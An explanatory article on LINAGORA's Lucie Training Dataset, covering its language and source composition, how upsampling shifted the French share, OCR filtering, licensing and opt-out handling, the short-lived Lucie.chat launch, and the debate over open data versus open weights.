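# The Lucie Training Dataset and LINAGORA's case for open training data

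## What the Lucie Training Dataset contains and how much of it is French

The Lucie Training Dataset is a public collection of text and computer code for training language models. It holds about 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and French is its largest language. LINAGORA, a French open-source software company, published the dataset with the OpenLLM-France community in January 2025. They released Lucie-7B, the language model they had trained on it, at the same time.

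LINAGORA launched the OpenLLM France community in July 2023 with about twenty companies and organisations. By March 2025 its forum had more than 1,100 members, according to *Lucie 7B*, a talk by LINAGORA's research director (Lorré, 2025). On its code page, the community says it aims to build "truly Open Source" language models. A research project of the same name began in September 2024, with nine partners and two years of funding from the public investment bank Bpifrance, according to OpenLLM France's website.

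The Lucie Training Dataset is the text used to pretrain Lucie-7B, a model with about 6.7 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and the same architecture as Meta's Llama 3.1. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token. For Lucie-7B, it took about 550,000 GPU hours on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay, according to OpenLLM France's *Model Card for Lucie-7B*. The model then went through instruction tuning, a shorter round of training on example requests and answers, so that it responds to users.

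The Lucie Training Dataset has two reported sizes. The raw corpus, with each collected text counted once, is about 2.3 trillion tokens. The training mix is about 3.1 trillion because the team used some sources more than once in main pretraining. Hunter (2025), in *OpenLLM France*, gives both figures as "3 trillion tokens (2.3 trillion unique)". Two chart captions in the team's technical paper mistakenly use "billion" where the tables add up to trillions.

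### Why the team wanted so much French

The team set out to collect at least as much French as English. In the slides, Lorré explains why with the example of Llama 3, which Meta pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, only 5% of them in languages other than English. A model trained on that mix can still write passable French, but LINAGORA is also concerned about the content. Lorré says a mostly English corpus covers history, politics, art, religion, social practices and cooking from an English-speaking point of view. Hunter, who works on the models at LINAGORA, adds ethics and law. Hunter also concedes that the situation is improving, and that developers disclose so little about their language proportions that outsiders can hardly measure it.

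LINAGORA trained its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with the same aim. A tokenizer built mostly on English tends to split French words into many small pieces, so French text takes more tokens and more computation to process. LINAGORA's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 65,024 tokens and was trained on a sample balanced between code and the five natural languages of the corpus: French, English, German, Spanish and Italian. It averages about 1.5 tokens per word in natural languages. Hunter illustrates how words are split with *chocolaterie*, which becomes *ch*, *ocol*, *ater* and *ie*.

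### The corpus by category

Almost three quarters of the raw corpus is web text. The counts below are in billions of tokens and exclude texts from Persée, an archive of French scholarly journals, which the team used in training but did not publish.

| Category | All languages | French | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1,715.8 | 741.0 | RedPajama, FineWebEdu |
| Code | 229.0 | – | The Stack |
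| Newspapers | 135.9 | 121.6 | GallicaPress, American Stories |
| Technical papers | 105.4 | 33.9 | PeS2o, HAL, French theses |
| Books | 31.5 | 25.6 | Gallica monographs, Project Gutenberg |
| Parallel text | 25.9 | – | CroissantAligned, Europarl |
| Law and parliament | 23.3 | 2.1 | FreeLaw, Eurovoc, French public records |
| Wikis | 19.3 | 3.9 | Wikipedia, Wikisource, Wiktionary |
| Mathematics | 14.6 | – | MathPile, DM Mathematics |
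| Forums | 12.4 | – | Stack Exchange, Ubuntu chat logs |
| Dialogue | 1.8 | 0.6 | Claire, YouTube |
| Total | 2,314.9 | 928.6 | |

Each named source is a subset of the dataset. All the web text originally comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most large training corpora draw on. Lucie takes its French, German, Spanish and Italian pages from RedPajama, a very large collection that leaves much of the filtering to its users. It takes its English pages from FineWebEdu, whose makers had already used a classifier to select pages of educational value.

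The newspapers are nearly all French. GallicaPress consists of periodicals that the French national library has scanned for its digital collection, Gallica. The technical writing is mostly in English. PeS2o, a set of English-language research papers, supplies 65.4 billion tokens, compared with 16.2 billion from HAL, the French open archive of research, 14.1 billion from doctoral theses and 3.6 billion from the humanities publisher OpenEdition.

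The Lucie Training Dataset includes millions of French public records, but most are short and they add up to relatively little text. The dataset's page on the sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenLLM France's *Lucie-Training-Dataset*, lists 1.83 million interventions in parliament, 673,000 amendments, 189,000 written questions and 621,000 entries of legislation. All the French legal and parliamentary text totals only about 2 billion tokens, compared with 14 billion for the United States court opinions in the FreeLaw subset.

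Dialogue is even scarcer. It includes transcribed conversations in the Claire subset, French YouTube transcripts, and Stac, an English set with 45 records. Parallel text, which pairs passages with their translations, is almost all French and English, and the team counted it separately from both languages. The code covers thirty programming and markup languages, including Python, Java, Fortran, and TeX.

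Row counts on Hugging Face are a poor guide to the dataset's size because its 108 subsets overlap. A French Wikipedia article, for example, appears under Wikipedia, French Wikipedia, French and natural language. *Lucie LLM*, OpenLLM France's page for the Lucie releases, shows 10.9 billion rows for the dataset, while the view that loads everything once has an estimated 3.47 billion.

### Three measures of the French share

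French makes up 40% of the published tokens (928.6 billion of 2,314.9 billion) and 43% of the words (583.7 billion of 1,356.0 billion). The difference comes almost entirely from code, which has a larger share of the tokens than of the words. Code is full of symbols, indentation and invented names, and it averages about 4.5 tokens per word by the team's counts, compared with about 1.6 for French. Without code, French makes up between 44% and 45% of the dataset by either measure.

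The tables in the team's paper show that French is the largest share of the data, one and a half times the English share, but well short of a majority, though the paper sometimes calls it "the majority".

The share of the training mix is lower, at 32.4%, and here English edges ahead.

| | Share of raw corpus | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1% | 32.4% |
| English | 26.4% | 33.2% |
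| Code | 9.9% | 14.7% |
| German | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| Spanish | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| Italian | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Parallel text | 1.1% | 2.5% |

The right-hand column comes from the model card. Lorré's slides give a slightly higher figure for French, 33%. The 40% is French's share of the data LINAGORA gathered, and the 32% is its share of the data as used in training the model. The first figure comfortably meets the aim of having at least as much French as English, but the second meets it only roughly.

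### How 40% became 32%

The two columns differ because the team repeated other data more, not because it removed any French. Lorré calls this step "upsampling", which means passing a subset through training more than once, and says it favoured English and the higher-quality subsets. The team trained the model on French web text and the Gallica newspapers once, on FineWebEdu one and a half times (repeating half of the subset), and on PeS2o two and a half times.

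The calculation starts from exact totals that Hunter (2024) gave in *Towards more open LLM pretraining* two months before the release. The original corpus had 2,320.6 billion tokens, and the final mix had 3,121.7 billion. The figure for the original corpus is about 5.8 billion above the published total, and the Persée texts account for the difference. The figure for the final mix matches the model card, which records 762,144,586 training samples of 4,096 tokens each, or 3,121.7 billion tokens.

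For French, in billions of tokens:

- Web text: 741.0 × 1 = 741.0
- Gallica newspapers: 121.6 × 1 = 121.6
- Everything else in French, Persée included: 71.7, seen about twice on average = about 147
- Total: about 1,010, or 32.4% of 3,121.7

For English:

- FineWebEdu: 467.8 × 1.5 = 701.8
- PeS2o: 65.4 × 2.5 = 163.4
- Everything else in English: 78.7, seen a little over twice on average = about 171
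- Total: about 1,036, or 33.2% of 3,121.7

(The two averages for "everything else" follow by subtraction from the published shares. Individual subsets vary around them.)

Repetition increased the amount of French text by about 8% and English text by about 69%. It added about 800 billion tokens to the mix in total, of which more than half were English, over a quarter were code, and less than a tenth were French. The extra half-pass through FineWebEdu alone added 234 billion tokens, three times what French gained from all its repeated subsets.

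Outside the web and newspapers, French subsets were repeated about as often as their English counterparts, so good French text was not neglected. But there was far less of it to repeat: 72 billion tokens, compared with 863 billion in the two big subsets used only once in training. By Lorré's figures, the same weighting cut the web's share of the mix from 74% to 63%. Since four fifths of the French was web text, the French share fell too.

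All these shares describe the main pretraining phase. Two more phases followed, of 5 billion tokens each. One trained the model to handle passages of up to 32,000 tokens. The other, called annealing, lowered the learning rate to zero while training on high-quality data, some of it new, with an emphasis on mathematics. Together they make up about 0.3% of the training, too little to noticeably change the language proportions.

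### What the French part is made of

About 80% of the French in the raw corpus is filtered web text from RedPajama. Another 16% is scanned newspapers (121.6 billion tokens) and books (25.2 billion) from Gallica. The remaining text, about 4% or 41 billion tokens, includes research papers and theses, Wikipedia, laws and debates, and conversations.

The Gallica material is in the public domain, which for French newspapers and periodicals generally means publication more than seventy years ago. A related public collection of Gallica newspapers, compiled with the community's cooperation, shows what this kind of text is like. It includes a beekeepers' bulletin from 1858, price lists from the Paris stock exchange, a parish newsletter from 1914 and a Resistance paper from February 1945. Such text bears on the argument from culture because it is French in subject as well as language, and few other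 training corpora had much of it. It also carries the opinions of its time and doesn't cover France since the 1950s. For the present day, Lucie depends on the web and, to a lesser extent, on the theses and public records.

LINAGORA had few alternatives for French data. According to Hunter's 2025 slides, when the team selected French data for its next models, it found about 500 billion tokens of the best web text, "still less good than their English counterparts", and about 225 billion from outside the web, nearly all of it scanned. Hunter notes that government text is good but scarce. Lucie's corpus has more French web text (741 billion tokens) and somewhat less French text from elsewhere (188 billion). The token counts may not be strictly comparable, but the drop in web text suggests that the team later became more selective.

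Scarcity also limits the share of French in a larger model's training data. The successor family, Luciole, again used about 30% French in a mix of about 5 trillion tokens, or about 1.5 trillion tokens of French. That is twice the supply that Hunter counts. To use that much French, a developer has to repeat text, accept lower-quality text or find another source. OpenLLM France's *Luciole 1B Instruct 1.1* nevertheless announces plans for models with higher proportions of French.

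### Filtering the scanned pages

Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts scanned pages into text by identifying the letters in each image. It often misreads old newsprint because the ink has faded or columns run into one another, and the national library has been digitising since the mid-2000s with tools of uneven quality. A model trained on the resulting text also learns the errors, and the Gallica subsets are large enough for this to matter.

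In version 1.1 of the dataset, the team filtered the Gallica text by perplexity. This is a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model typically gives the right token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Clean French prose gets a low value from a model of French. A line of misread letters gets a very high one, because hardly any of its fragments are likely to follow one another. The team set thresholds and discarded text that fell outside them.

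The method is useful because it needs no information about the scan. But it measures how unfamiliar the text is, and bad OCR is only one cause of unfamiliarity. A table of share prices or a page in archaic spelling can also score badly, even when every character is correct.

For version 1.2, the team used the scores that come with Gallica's scans, which estimate, out of 100, how accurately the software recognised the text. It kept only documents with a score of at least 90. This is a more direct test of the text's accuracy, but a coarse one. In a displayed sample of ten documents from the related newspaper collection, three score below 90. One is the Resistance paper *Le Franc-tireur*, with a score of 76, whose opening lines turn "République" into "RÉPVBLJQUE". Another is a 1902 issue of the Catholic daily *La Croix*, which scores 71 though its first sentence is perfectly legible. The beekeepers'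 bulletin scores 99 and would easily pass, yet near the top, where the subscription price should be, the text has "Inboiinemcnt" for *abonnement* (subscription). The bulletin's 1,060 pages form a single record with one score, so a threshold can only keep or drop them all.

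## Why LINAGORA says open weights are not enough, and the case for open weights

Outsiders can judge a filter like this one because LINAGORA published the text that passed it. Most developers who release a language model publish its weights, the trained parameters needed to run it, but keep the training data private. LINAGORA holds that a model released this way, called an open-weight model, is not open source. It held this view before Lucie. In a November 2023 press release, LINAGORA (2023) promised "truly open source" French AI built on public and open training data. The following February, its managing director, Michel-Marie Maudet, devoted a slide to "OPEN WEIGHTS ≠ OPEN SOURCE" at a conference in Brussels.

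### What LINAGORA asks for

In that talk, *Paving the way to sovereign and open source AI*, Maudet (2024) set three conditions. The developer must release the code under a recognised open-source licence. The model's licence must not restrict who uses it or for what. And 100% of the training data must be public, "in a format that allows for investigation of the model's biases" and for retraining. DebConf's *Michel-Marie MAUDET* (2025), a speaker profile for a meeting of developers of the free operating system Debian, gives the same three conditions.

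Hunter (2025), in *Construire des LLM de taille moyenne véritablement ouverts, centrés sur le français*, also sets three conditions: a licence that does not restrict use of the model, complete transparency about training methods, and training data under an open licence.

The two lists differ on the data. Maudet asks that people be able to obtain it, and Hunter asks that they also have the legal right to reuse it. A corpus that anyone may download, but only for non-commercial purposes, would meet Maudet's requirement but not Hunter's. In March 2025, presenting the Open Source Initiative's definition, Lorré asked for a complete list of the datasets and "the actual datasets when allowed", which is less than either Maudet or Hunter asks for. Under that wording, a developer with no right to republish a source can name it instead.

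LINAGORA's descriptions of Lucie vary in the same way. In its abstract for a June 2025 software conference, OW2's *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie training dataset* (2025), LINAGORA promises "almost all datasets". A month later, in *apt install lucie --from-source*, Maudet (2025) offered the Debian developers a model with every component under a free licence, "even the full dataset". The first description is the accurate one, since the Persée texts are missing.

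### What LINAGORA has said about Mistral and Meta

The best-known open-weight models in France are Meta's Llama series and those of Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in April 2023. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on Lucie, classifies both Llama and Mistral 7B as "open-weight" and notes that Mistral's training set is unknown. No published LINAGORA statement appears to go further by naming both companies and saying that their models are not open.

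LINAGORA's speakers usually criticise practices without naming companies. In 2024, Maudet wanted to change the "bad LLM training practices" of both closed and open-weight models, but gave only ChatGPT as an example. In *Open, Transparent, and Responsible AI* (2025), Neugebauer objected to models whose "training data is secret" and named no company.

### The argument against stopping at the weights

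Hunter first grants that open weights are useful because they permit fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts the finished parameters with a much smaller amount of new text. LINAGORA made its first model, Claire, this way, by training the open-weight model Falcon 7B further on French dialogue. By Maudet's figures, that took 1,000 GPU hours, less than one five-hundredth of the GPU time used to pretrain Lucie-7B. In its 2023 press release, LINAGORA called Claire an open-source model, a label that would be hard to defend under the conditions LINAGORA set a few months later.

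Hunter objects that fine-tuning can't fix everything, because the new model inherits the biases of the old one. The Claire team gave an example in slides from the same Brussels conference (OpenLLM France, 2024), which showed a Mistral model completing a French sentence about how to make *bœuf bourguignon*. It replied that one should start with a good wine, then translated the sentence into English and attributed it to Julia Child, the American cookery writer. This is a single output, chosen because it is funny, and it doesn't measure how common the problem is. But it illustrates the kind of bias the team had in mind, where a model writes good French but draws on American culture. A few million words of extra French might not remove that bias.

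The new model also inherits data that nobody outside the original company can inspect. The French data protection authority, CNIL, notes in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* that models can memorise parts of their training text and reproduce them later. In *Open source AI project*, CNIL's research lab asks how anyone could find all the models that might have absorbed false information about a person from a dataset. People can search a published corpus for their own name, but if they have only the weights, they have to prompt the model, which may have been trained on text containing the name even if it doesn't produce it.

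Hunter also says that with only open weights, outside researchers can study just the final stages of training. They can compare ways of fine-tuning a model, but they can't find out what would have happened with twice as many newspapers or half as much English, because those choices were made before fine-tuning. To study those choices, researchers need the original data and, ideally, copies of the model saved during training, which LINAGORA also published for Lucie.

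Last, Hunter argues that open weights leave the knowledge of how to pretrain a model with "a select few", and that the cost of pretraining makes this worse. Publishing the data helps spread the knowledge but doesn't lower the cost. Pretraining Lucie took 512 high-end GPUs about six weeks, so very few people could afford to repeat it, even with the data. Searching the corpus, training a small model on part of it, or using its French sources in another project would be cheaper and more realistic.

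In 2024 Maudet also argued for a small, carefully chosen corpus, under the motto "Small is beautiful", in contrast to the "poor-quality, uncontrolled" corpora of other developers. The Lucie he announced for April 2024 was to be trained on about 370 billion tokens: 140 billion of French, 45 billion of English, 3 billion each of German and Spanish, and 180 billion of code, with the amount of Italian still to be decided. None of the sources he named was a general crawl of the web. The corpus that LINAGORA published nine months after that date is six times as large, and almost three quarters of it comes from Common Crawl. In size and origin it looks much more like the corpora he was criticising, and it differs from them mainly in being open to inspection.

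### The case for open weights

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath on 12 May 2026 that Mistral had given its models to the world, and that anyone could take them, modify them and run them wherever they wanted (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He called this a technique of decentralisation, meant to dislodge the established companies. In an earlier interview, he had presented open source as the way to compete with richer rivals (Goldman, *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, 2025). A Mistral representative also told a city of Paris hearing that open release shares knowledge and lets start-ups and large companies build applications for free (Ville de Paris, 2025).

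These freedoms are substantial, and none of them requires the training data. A hospital or ministry that has downloaded a model can run it on its own machines without sending documents to anyone, and the developer can't later cut off access. The hospital or ministry can also test the model as much as it likes. The Claire team found its Julia Child example this way, without seeing any of Mistral's training data. For someone choosing a model for a particular job, testing it is usually more informative than searching through trillions of tokens of training data.

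Companies also have reasons to keep their data secret. CSPLA (2024), a French government advisory body on copyright, describes collecting quality data as strategically important to AI developers at a time when the supply of human writing on the web is shrinking. A company that publishes its corpus gives its selection work to competitors and evidence to anyone who might sue. Mensch complained to the inquiry that data protection law, copyright law, the rules on text and data mining and the EU's AI Act impose slightly different requirements on much the same data, and that each of the 27 member states enforces them through its own authority. He did not offer this as a reason for secrecy, but it could be one.

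Both of those reasons protect the developer, and the public may not care about them. Privacy is a better reason. Web text contains personal information, as the Claire team acknowledged in its slides, and a developer who republishes the text makes another copy of it, in bulk and in a convenient format. LINAGORA can reply that the pages were already public and that secrecy only hides the problem. But a person who wants a page forgotten still has one more copy to worry about.

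Performance is another argument for open weights. Hunter admits that open models struggle to compete with open-weight ones, and asks whether they need to. OpenLLM France says on its website that its approach to data "may impact model performance" and that the long-term benefits to research outweigh the loss. Large organisations are evidently willing to buy from a company that doesn't publish its training data. Mensch listed BNP Paribas, TotalEnergies, Stellantis and the national employment agency among Mistral's customers, and expected revenue of a billion euros by the end of 2026.

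Mensch and LINAGORA share some concerns about culture. He told the inquiry that AI shapes language, ethics and how a culture is represented, and that without its own models Europe would depend on American and Chinese choices and the biases that come with them. His remedy is a European company that trains its own models, while LINAGORA's is a corpus that anyone can examine. Mensch also said that Mistral has to train large models itself to know what is in them and control them. This comes close to conceding Hunter's point, since a customer who only downloads the weights has not trained the model and doesn't have that knowledge.

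### What the benchmarks say about the cost

In results from early 2025, Lucie-7B was clearly behind Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in English. Gouvert and colleagues describe it as more comparable to Llama 2 than to Llama 3. According to Lorré's slides, the weakness was in three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The gap was smaller in French, where Lorré called Lucie "state-of-the-art."

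Too much else differed to attribute the gap to using only data that can be published. Llama 3's pretraining data were nearly five times the size of Lucie's training mix, and about 14 trillion tokens of them were English and code, compared with about 1.5 trillion for Lucie. On those numbers alone, one would expect Lucie to be worse in English. Llama 3's other languages together came to about 750 billion tokens, fewer than Lucie was trained on in French alone, so the language balance could also explain why Lucie did relatively well in French.

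Data quality matters as well, and Lucie's training provides some evidence of this. Its GSM8K score rose from 8.4% to 23.5% with the mathematics-heavy annealing phase, which made up about a sixth of one percent of the training. If so little text can nearly triple a score, two models with equally open data could easily score very differently, depending on what data their developers chose and when they used it. Gouvert and colleagues point to language balance and data quality when they discuss the results.

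A fair test would compare two models of the same size, trained for equally long on the same mix of languages, one restricted to publishable data and the other not. The comparison with Llama and Mistral falls well short of this. Openness probably did hurt Lucie's performance, since it ruled out sources that LINAGORA could not republish, but we can't determine how much from these scores.

The cost is easier to see in instruction tuning. Hunter says that the example requests and answers it uses are "even less open, even less French" than pretraining data. Paying people to write them is expensive, and generating them with another company's model brings in that model's biases and raises the question of openness again. Mistral can afford to pay people, and Mensch told the inquiry that its annotators now have doctorates.

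### Lucie.chat

Lucie's public launch exposed this weakness. On 23 January 2025 LINAGORA opened a chat site, Lucie.chat, for what Le Bonbon's *"Lucie," the French AI supported by the government, shut down* (2025) describes as a one-month trial. It closed the site two days later, after users had been sharing Lucie's answers on social media. Asked to multiply 5 by (3+2), Lucie gave 17, the result of ignoring the brackets. *French AI chatbot taken offline after wild answers led to online ridicule* (Guy, 2025) reports that it also described cow's eggs as nutritious and gave the square root of a goat as one.

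LINAGORA explained that the model had not finished its training as an assistant. In the statement quoted in *Œufs de vache, erreurs de calcul... Les concepteurs de Lucie* (Sugy, 2025), the company said it knew the instruction phase was only partial but had wrongly thought it could put the site online anyway. It had also hoped to collect instruction data from the site's users. Maudet told Guy that the team would update the model and test it privately before another public launch.

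Incomplete instruction tuning is a reasonable explanation for much of this, though perhaps not for the arithmetic, since the underlying model failed about three in four GSM8K problems even after the annealing phase. Sugy also reports LINAGORA as saying that Lucie was limited because it had access only to French, open-source data. That can't be true of pretraining, where two thirds of the mix was not French, but it may have been true of the instruction data.

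The mockery was partly due to people's expectations. They compared Lucie with ChatGPT, and an account run by the education ministry had announced that a version for schools should follow during 2025. Gouvert and colleagues say they did not intend Lucie to be an assistant like ChatGPT. By March, Lorré was reporting that the instruction-tuned version beat Llama 2 at mathematics and was competitive with Mistral's equivalent, but fell short of Llama 3.1. Hunter advises other teams building an open French model to warn everyone that they are not making a French ChatGPT.

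## How the sources and licences were documented, and where the record has gaps

LINAGORA's main claim for Lucie is that anyone can inspect the data behind it, and the failure of Lucie.chat had little bearing on that claim. On its website, OpenLLM France says it republishes its datasets in the format used for training, so that outsiders can audit both the data and the models. For Lucie, this means the text after cleaning and filtering. The processed text is more useful than a list of sources, because two teams that clean the same web crawl end up with different text.

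### What an outsider can check

Each record in the dataset holds a text and, where the team had them, its source, web address, author, date and quality signals (scores that others can use for further filtering). The documentation gives the origin of each subset's text and any licence it carries. The team also published files that break the corpus down by subset and language. OpenLLM France's code page includes one program for compiling and filtering the training data and another for turning Wikipedia pages into plain text. Gouvert and colleagues released the data-preparation code under AGPL v3, an open-source licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code.

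An article from the French Wikipedia subset, which has 2.65 million records, is easy to trace. The web address leads to the current article, and Wikipedia keeps every earlier version and a list of contributors. A reader can therefore find the version from around the time of collection, run the team's conversion program on it and compare the result with the text in the dataset. The licence, which is just as easy to confirm, allows anyone to reuse the text, even commercially, if they credit it and share their version on the same terms.

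A French web page from RedPajama is harder to trace. If the page has changed or disappeared, the reader needs Common Crawl's archived copy. The reader can confirm that the page existed and see how filtering altered it, but the record does not establish who owns the text or on what terms others may copy it.

In early 2025, the Hugging Face viewer on OpenLLM France's dataset page displayed only the first 856,000 of about 3.47 billion rows, or roughly one in 4,000. Anyone who wants to search the full corpus for a name or a newspaper has to process the files themselves. They also need to note which version they are using, since the team changed its filtering of the Gallica text between versions 1.1 and 1.2.

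### The corpus by legal position

Readers can use the documentation to sort the corpus by reuse terms. The counts below, in billions of tokens, are calculated from the category totals and exclude Persée.

| Legal position | Main sources | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain | Gallica, Project Gutenberg | 153.1 | 6.6% |
| Public records | Court opinions, legislation, parliamentary debates | 23.3 | 1.0% |
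| Open licence, text | Wikipedia, Wikisource, Wiktionary | 19.3 | 0.8% |
| Open licence, code | The Stack | 229.0 | 9.9% |
| Non-commercial or no stated licence | Claire, Stac, YouTube | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| No stated data licence | RedPajama | 1,248.0 | 53.9% |
| Licence on the collection only | FineWebEdu | 467.8 | 20.2% |
| Mostly no stated licence | CroissantAligned and other parallel text | 25.9 | 1.1% |
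| Mixed | Research papers, mathematics, forums, American newspapers | 146.7 | 6.3% |

Even the public-domain text needed some legal work. Project Gutenberg, an American library of free e-books, follows American law, under which the publication date usually decides whether an old book is in the public domain. In France, copyright generally lasts until seventy years after the author's death. A book published in 1925 by an author who died in 1965 is in the public domain in the United States but protected in France until the end of 2035. The team therefore filtered the Gutenberg books by the author's date of death. Copyright may not be the only constraint on old texts, since the French national library's legal guide to AI, *Guide juridique IA* (BnF, 2026), also covers contractual conditions that can apply to heritage data.

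FineWebEdu's open licence covers the collection, but the people who wrote the pages keep their rights in them. RedPajama's text and the YouTube subset, which consists of subtitles, have no stated licence. CroissantAligned, the French and English parallel text, includes song lyrics, which usually belong to songwriters and music publishers.

Public-domain text, public records, wikis and code total 424.7 billion tokens, or 18% of the corpus, and more than half of that is code. Even if everything in the mixed row were openly licensed, the share would still be just under 25%. These categories contain about 153 billion tokens of French text with a clear legal status. Most of it is old newspapers, and all but about 6 billion tokens come from Gallica. This helps explain why Hunter (2024) warned shortly before the release that an open approach leads to "a heavy bias towards certain types of data".

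### How web text entered the plan

LINAGORA originally planned a corpus with much clearer rights. At a conference in February 2024, Maudet promised that Lucie would use "100 % open source datasets". In *Building Open Source Language Models*, presented at the same conference, Hunter (2024) listed five concerns about web data: personal information, toxicity, quality, format and duplication. The aim for Claire, the earlier model, had been a French dataset with "traceable licenses". For Lucie, Hunter planned to add Gallica, Wikipedia, open-access research and parliamentary and public speeches.

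The team collected roughly what it had promised. The published corpus has 188 billion tokens of non-web French, against the 140 billion planned, and it also exceeds the plan in English research text and code. Its non-web data totals about 599 billion tokens. The team then added 1,716 billion tokens of web text. It said it had decided to "gently relax" its limits on such data, but the addition almost quadrupled the corpus.

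The team probably included web data because it needed the quantity. Without it, the team would have had to repeat the other data about five times on average to reach the 3.1 trillion tokens of the training mix. By 2025, Hunter was describing web data as "very difficult to avoid".

### The European exception for text and data mining

European Union law offers a basis for training on web pages without asking each author for permission. A 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Rights holders can opt out, but for online material they must do so in a machine-readable form. Numeum's *La PI à l'heure de l'IA générative* (2024), a paper from the French digital industry's trade association, treats AI training as covered by this copyright exception.

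Maurel (2026), in a presentation for the University of Lille, describes a continuing debate among lawyers over whether the exception applies to training AI, and notes that a Hungarian court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice in 2025. Maurel also quotes an account of a ruling that read the exception narrowly and treated collecting and preparing data as a separate stage, which the exception might cover. Lucie's legal position therefore depends partly on a question that was still open when LINAGORA trained the model.

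To respect opt-outs, the team used robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch. It checked the sites in its web data as of July 2024 and dropped pages from any site that barred Common Crawl's bot. It also dropped pages from sites where it found no robots.txt file.

This was stricter than necessary in two ways. The team removed pages from sites that lacked the file, although those sites had not opted out by that route. It also applied the July 2024 rules to pages that Common Crawl had collected earlier, when some of the sites may not have objected.

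The filter still misses many possible objections. A newspaper might block OpenAI's bot but forget Common Crawl's, or put its reservation in its terms of use. Website operators also often don't own everything on their sites. If a fan site posts song lyrics and allows every bot, its robots.txt file doesn't show whether the songwriter objects.

Hunter calls the method "imperfect" and asks whether developers must apply new opt-outs retroactively, and what that would mean for open source. Retroactive opt-outs are harder to apply to a published corpus than to a private one, which a company can edit before it trains its next model. LINAGORA can delete a site's pages from Hugging Face, but it can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

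Stricter methods were used for two other corpora. Text for Common Pile, which is in English, was selected by licence, and text for the multilingual Common Corpus came from sources its makers knew and trusted. Hunter says both approaches led to a "severe restriction on token quantity". The figures for Lucie support this, since admitting only clearly reusable text would have removed at least three quarters of the corpus.

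A missing opt-out also permits much less than an open licence. An open licence lets people copy, change and republish a text. The mining exception lets them copy it for analysis but gives no general permission to publish the copies. LINAGORA therefore has a better legal argument for training on an unlicensed web page than for publishing the page in a dataset. Developers who keep their data private need to justify only the training.

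### Personal data

An opt-out filter does little for the people a page describes. The operator of a local sports club's website may allow Common Crawl to visit without the consent of every member named in the club's results. Hunter describes Lucie as compliant with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but no independent assessment of that claim appears to be public.

Before the data reached LINAGORA, FineWeb's developers had replaced email addresses and public IP addresses in FineWeb, the larger collection behind FineWebEdu. Programs can find these easily because they have a fixed format, but have far more trouble detecting personal information in a sentence that gives somebody's name, town and illness. Removing every name would ruin encyclopedia articles, court opinions and parliamentary debates. Because the Lucie text is public, researchers could measure how much sensitive information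 remains.

### What LINAGORA did not publish

The largest known omission from the published version of the main pretraining data is Persée, a collection of scholarly texts. After training had begun, the team found that the collection included copyrighted material, so they withheld the texts and listed their web addresses instead. The texts amount to 5.75 billion tokens, or 0.25% of the raw corpus. They made up a larger share of the tokens used in training, 0.37%, because the model was trained on them about twice.

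The list of addresses lets a reader look up individual articles, but rebuilding the subset would be harder. Persée lets anyone harvest document metadata, such as authors, titles and issues, but bulk access to the full text is "reserved and subject to certain conditions". An outsider would need Persée's agreement and would then have to process the articles as LINAGORA did.

This decision doesn't seem to follow a consistent rule. If copyrighted material were enough to keep a subset private, LINAGORA could not have published RedPajama or the song lyrics in CroissantAligned. Persée is a single institution with its own conditions of access, and its journals have identifiable publishers, whereas the owners of several hundred million web pages are much harder to identify or ask for permission. That may explain the different treatment, but the rights in the web pages remain unclear.

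The published dataset lacks some of the text used in annealing, the final phase of pretraining. This gap is smaller, but it may matter more. Part of the phase's 5 billion tokens came from four outside datasets, none of which is among the 108 subsets the repository listed in early 2025. The team last updated the dataset on 27 May 2025, and in August 2026 OpenLLM France's page for the Lucie releases still listed no separate dataset for annealing.

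Lucie's score on arithmetic word problems nearly tripled during this phase, which is also the part of pretraining that an outsider could most easily repeat. According to the model card from OpenLLM France, it took about 13 hours on 128 GPUs, or about 1,700 GPU hours, compared with 550,000 for all of pretraining. LINAGORA published the copies of the model it saved just before and during the context extension that preceded this phase, so a university lab could start from one of those and test the effect of different final data. To reproduce LINAGORA's run, the lab would first have to get the four datasets from their original publishers and match the mixture.

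Final training phases have grown since Lucie. According to OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Base*, the annealing phase of Luciole, Lucie's successor, used 0.5 trillion tokens, about a tenth of its pretraining, and included some instruction-style and reasoning data. A gap like Lucie's would be much more serious in a model trained this way. OpenLLM-France has also published a training dataset for Luciole.

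The instruction data fall further short of LINAGORA's ideal, because ChatGPT generated some of them and nobody outside OpenAI can examine its training data. OpenAI's terms also restrict the use of its output to develop competing models. LINAGORA released another version of the assistant trained on instructions written by people, so users can avoid this problem.

The nearest thing to an outside audit is the European Open Source AI Index's *Lucie*, an entry in an academic database that rates models by openness. It describes almost all the datasets as "outlined in detail" but notes that some data are not shared, and it makes a similar comment about the instruction data. This is a fairly loose check of the documentation. For the base model's data, the entry links to the human-written instruction set instead of the pretraining corpus.

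### Claims about copyright and licences

The team describes its approach as "minimizing copyrighted material", and it took real steps to do so. It filtered Gutenberg by European rules, removed sites that had opted out and withheld Persée. It also included only seven parts of the Pile, an older English-language collection that many developers have used. These parts include court opinions and Stack Exchange posts, but not Books3, a set of pirated books that led to lawsuits against several AI companies.

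Even so, most of the corpus is probably under copyright, because web pages make up 74% of the tokens and copyright applies automatically to original writing such as blog posts and news stories. "Minimizing" can therefore only mean that the team used less copyrighted text than it might have. A corpus built to the February 2024 plan would have contained far less copyrighted text.

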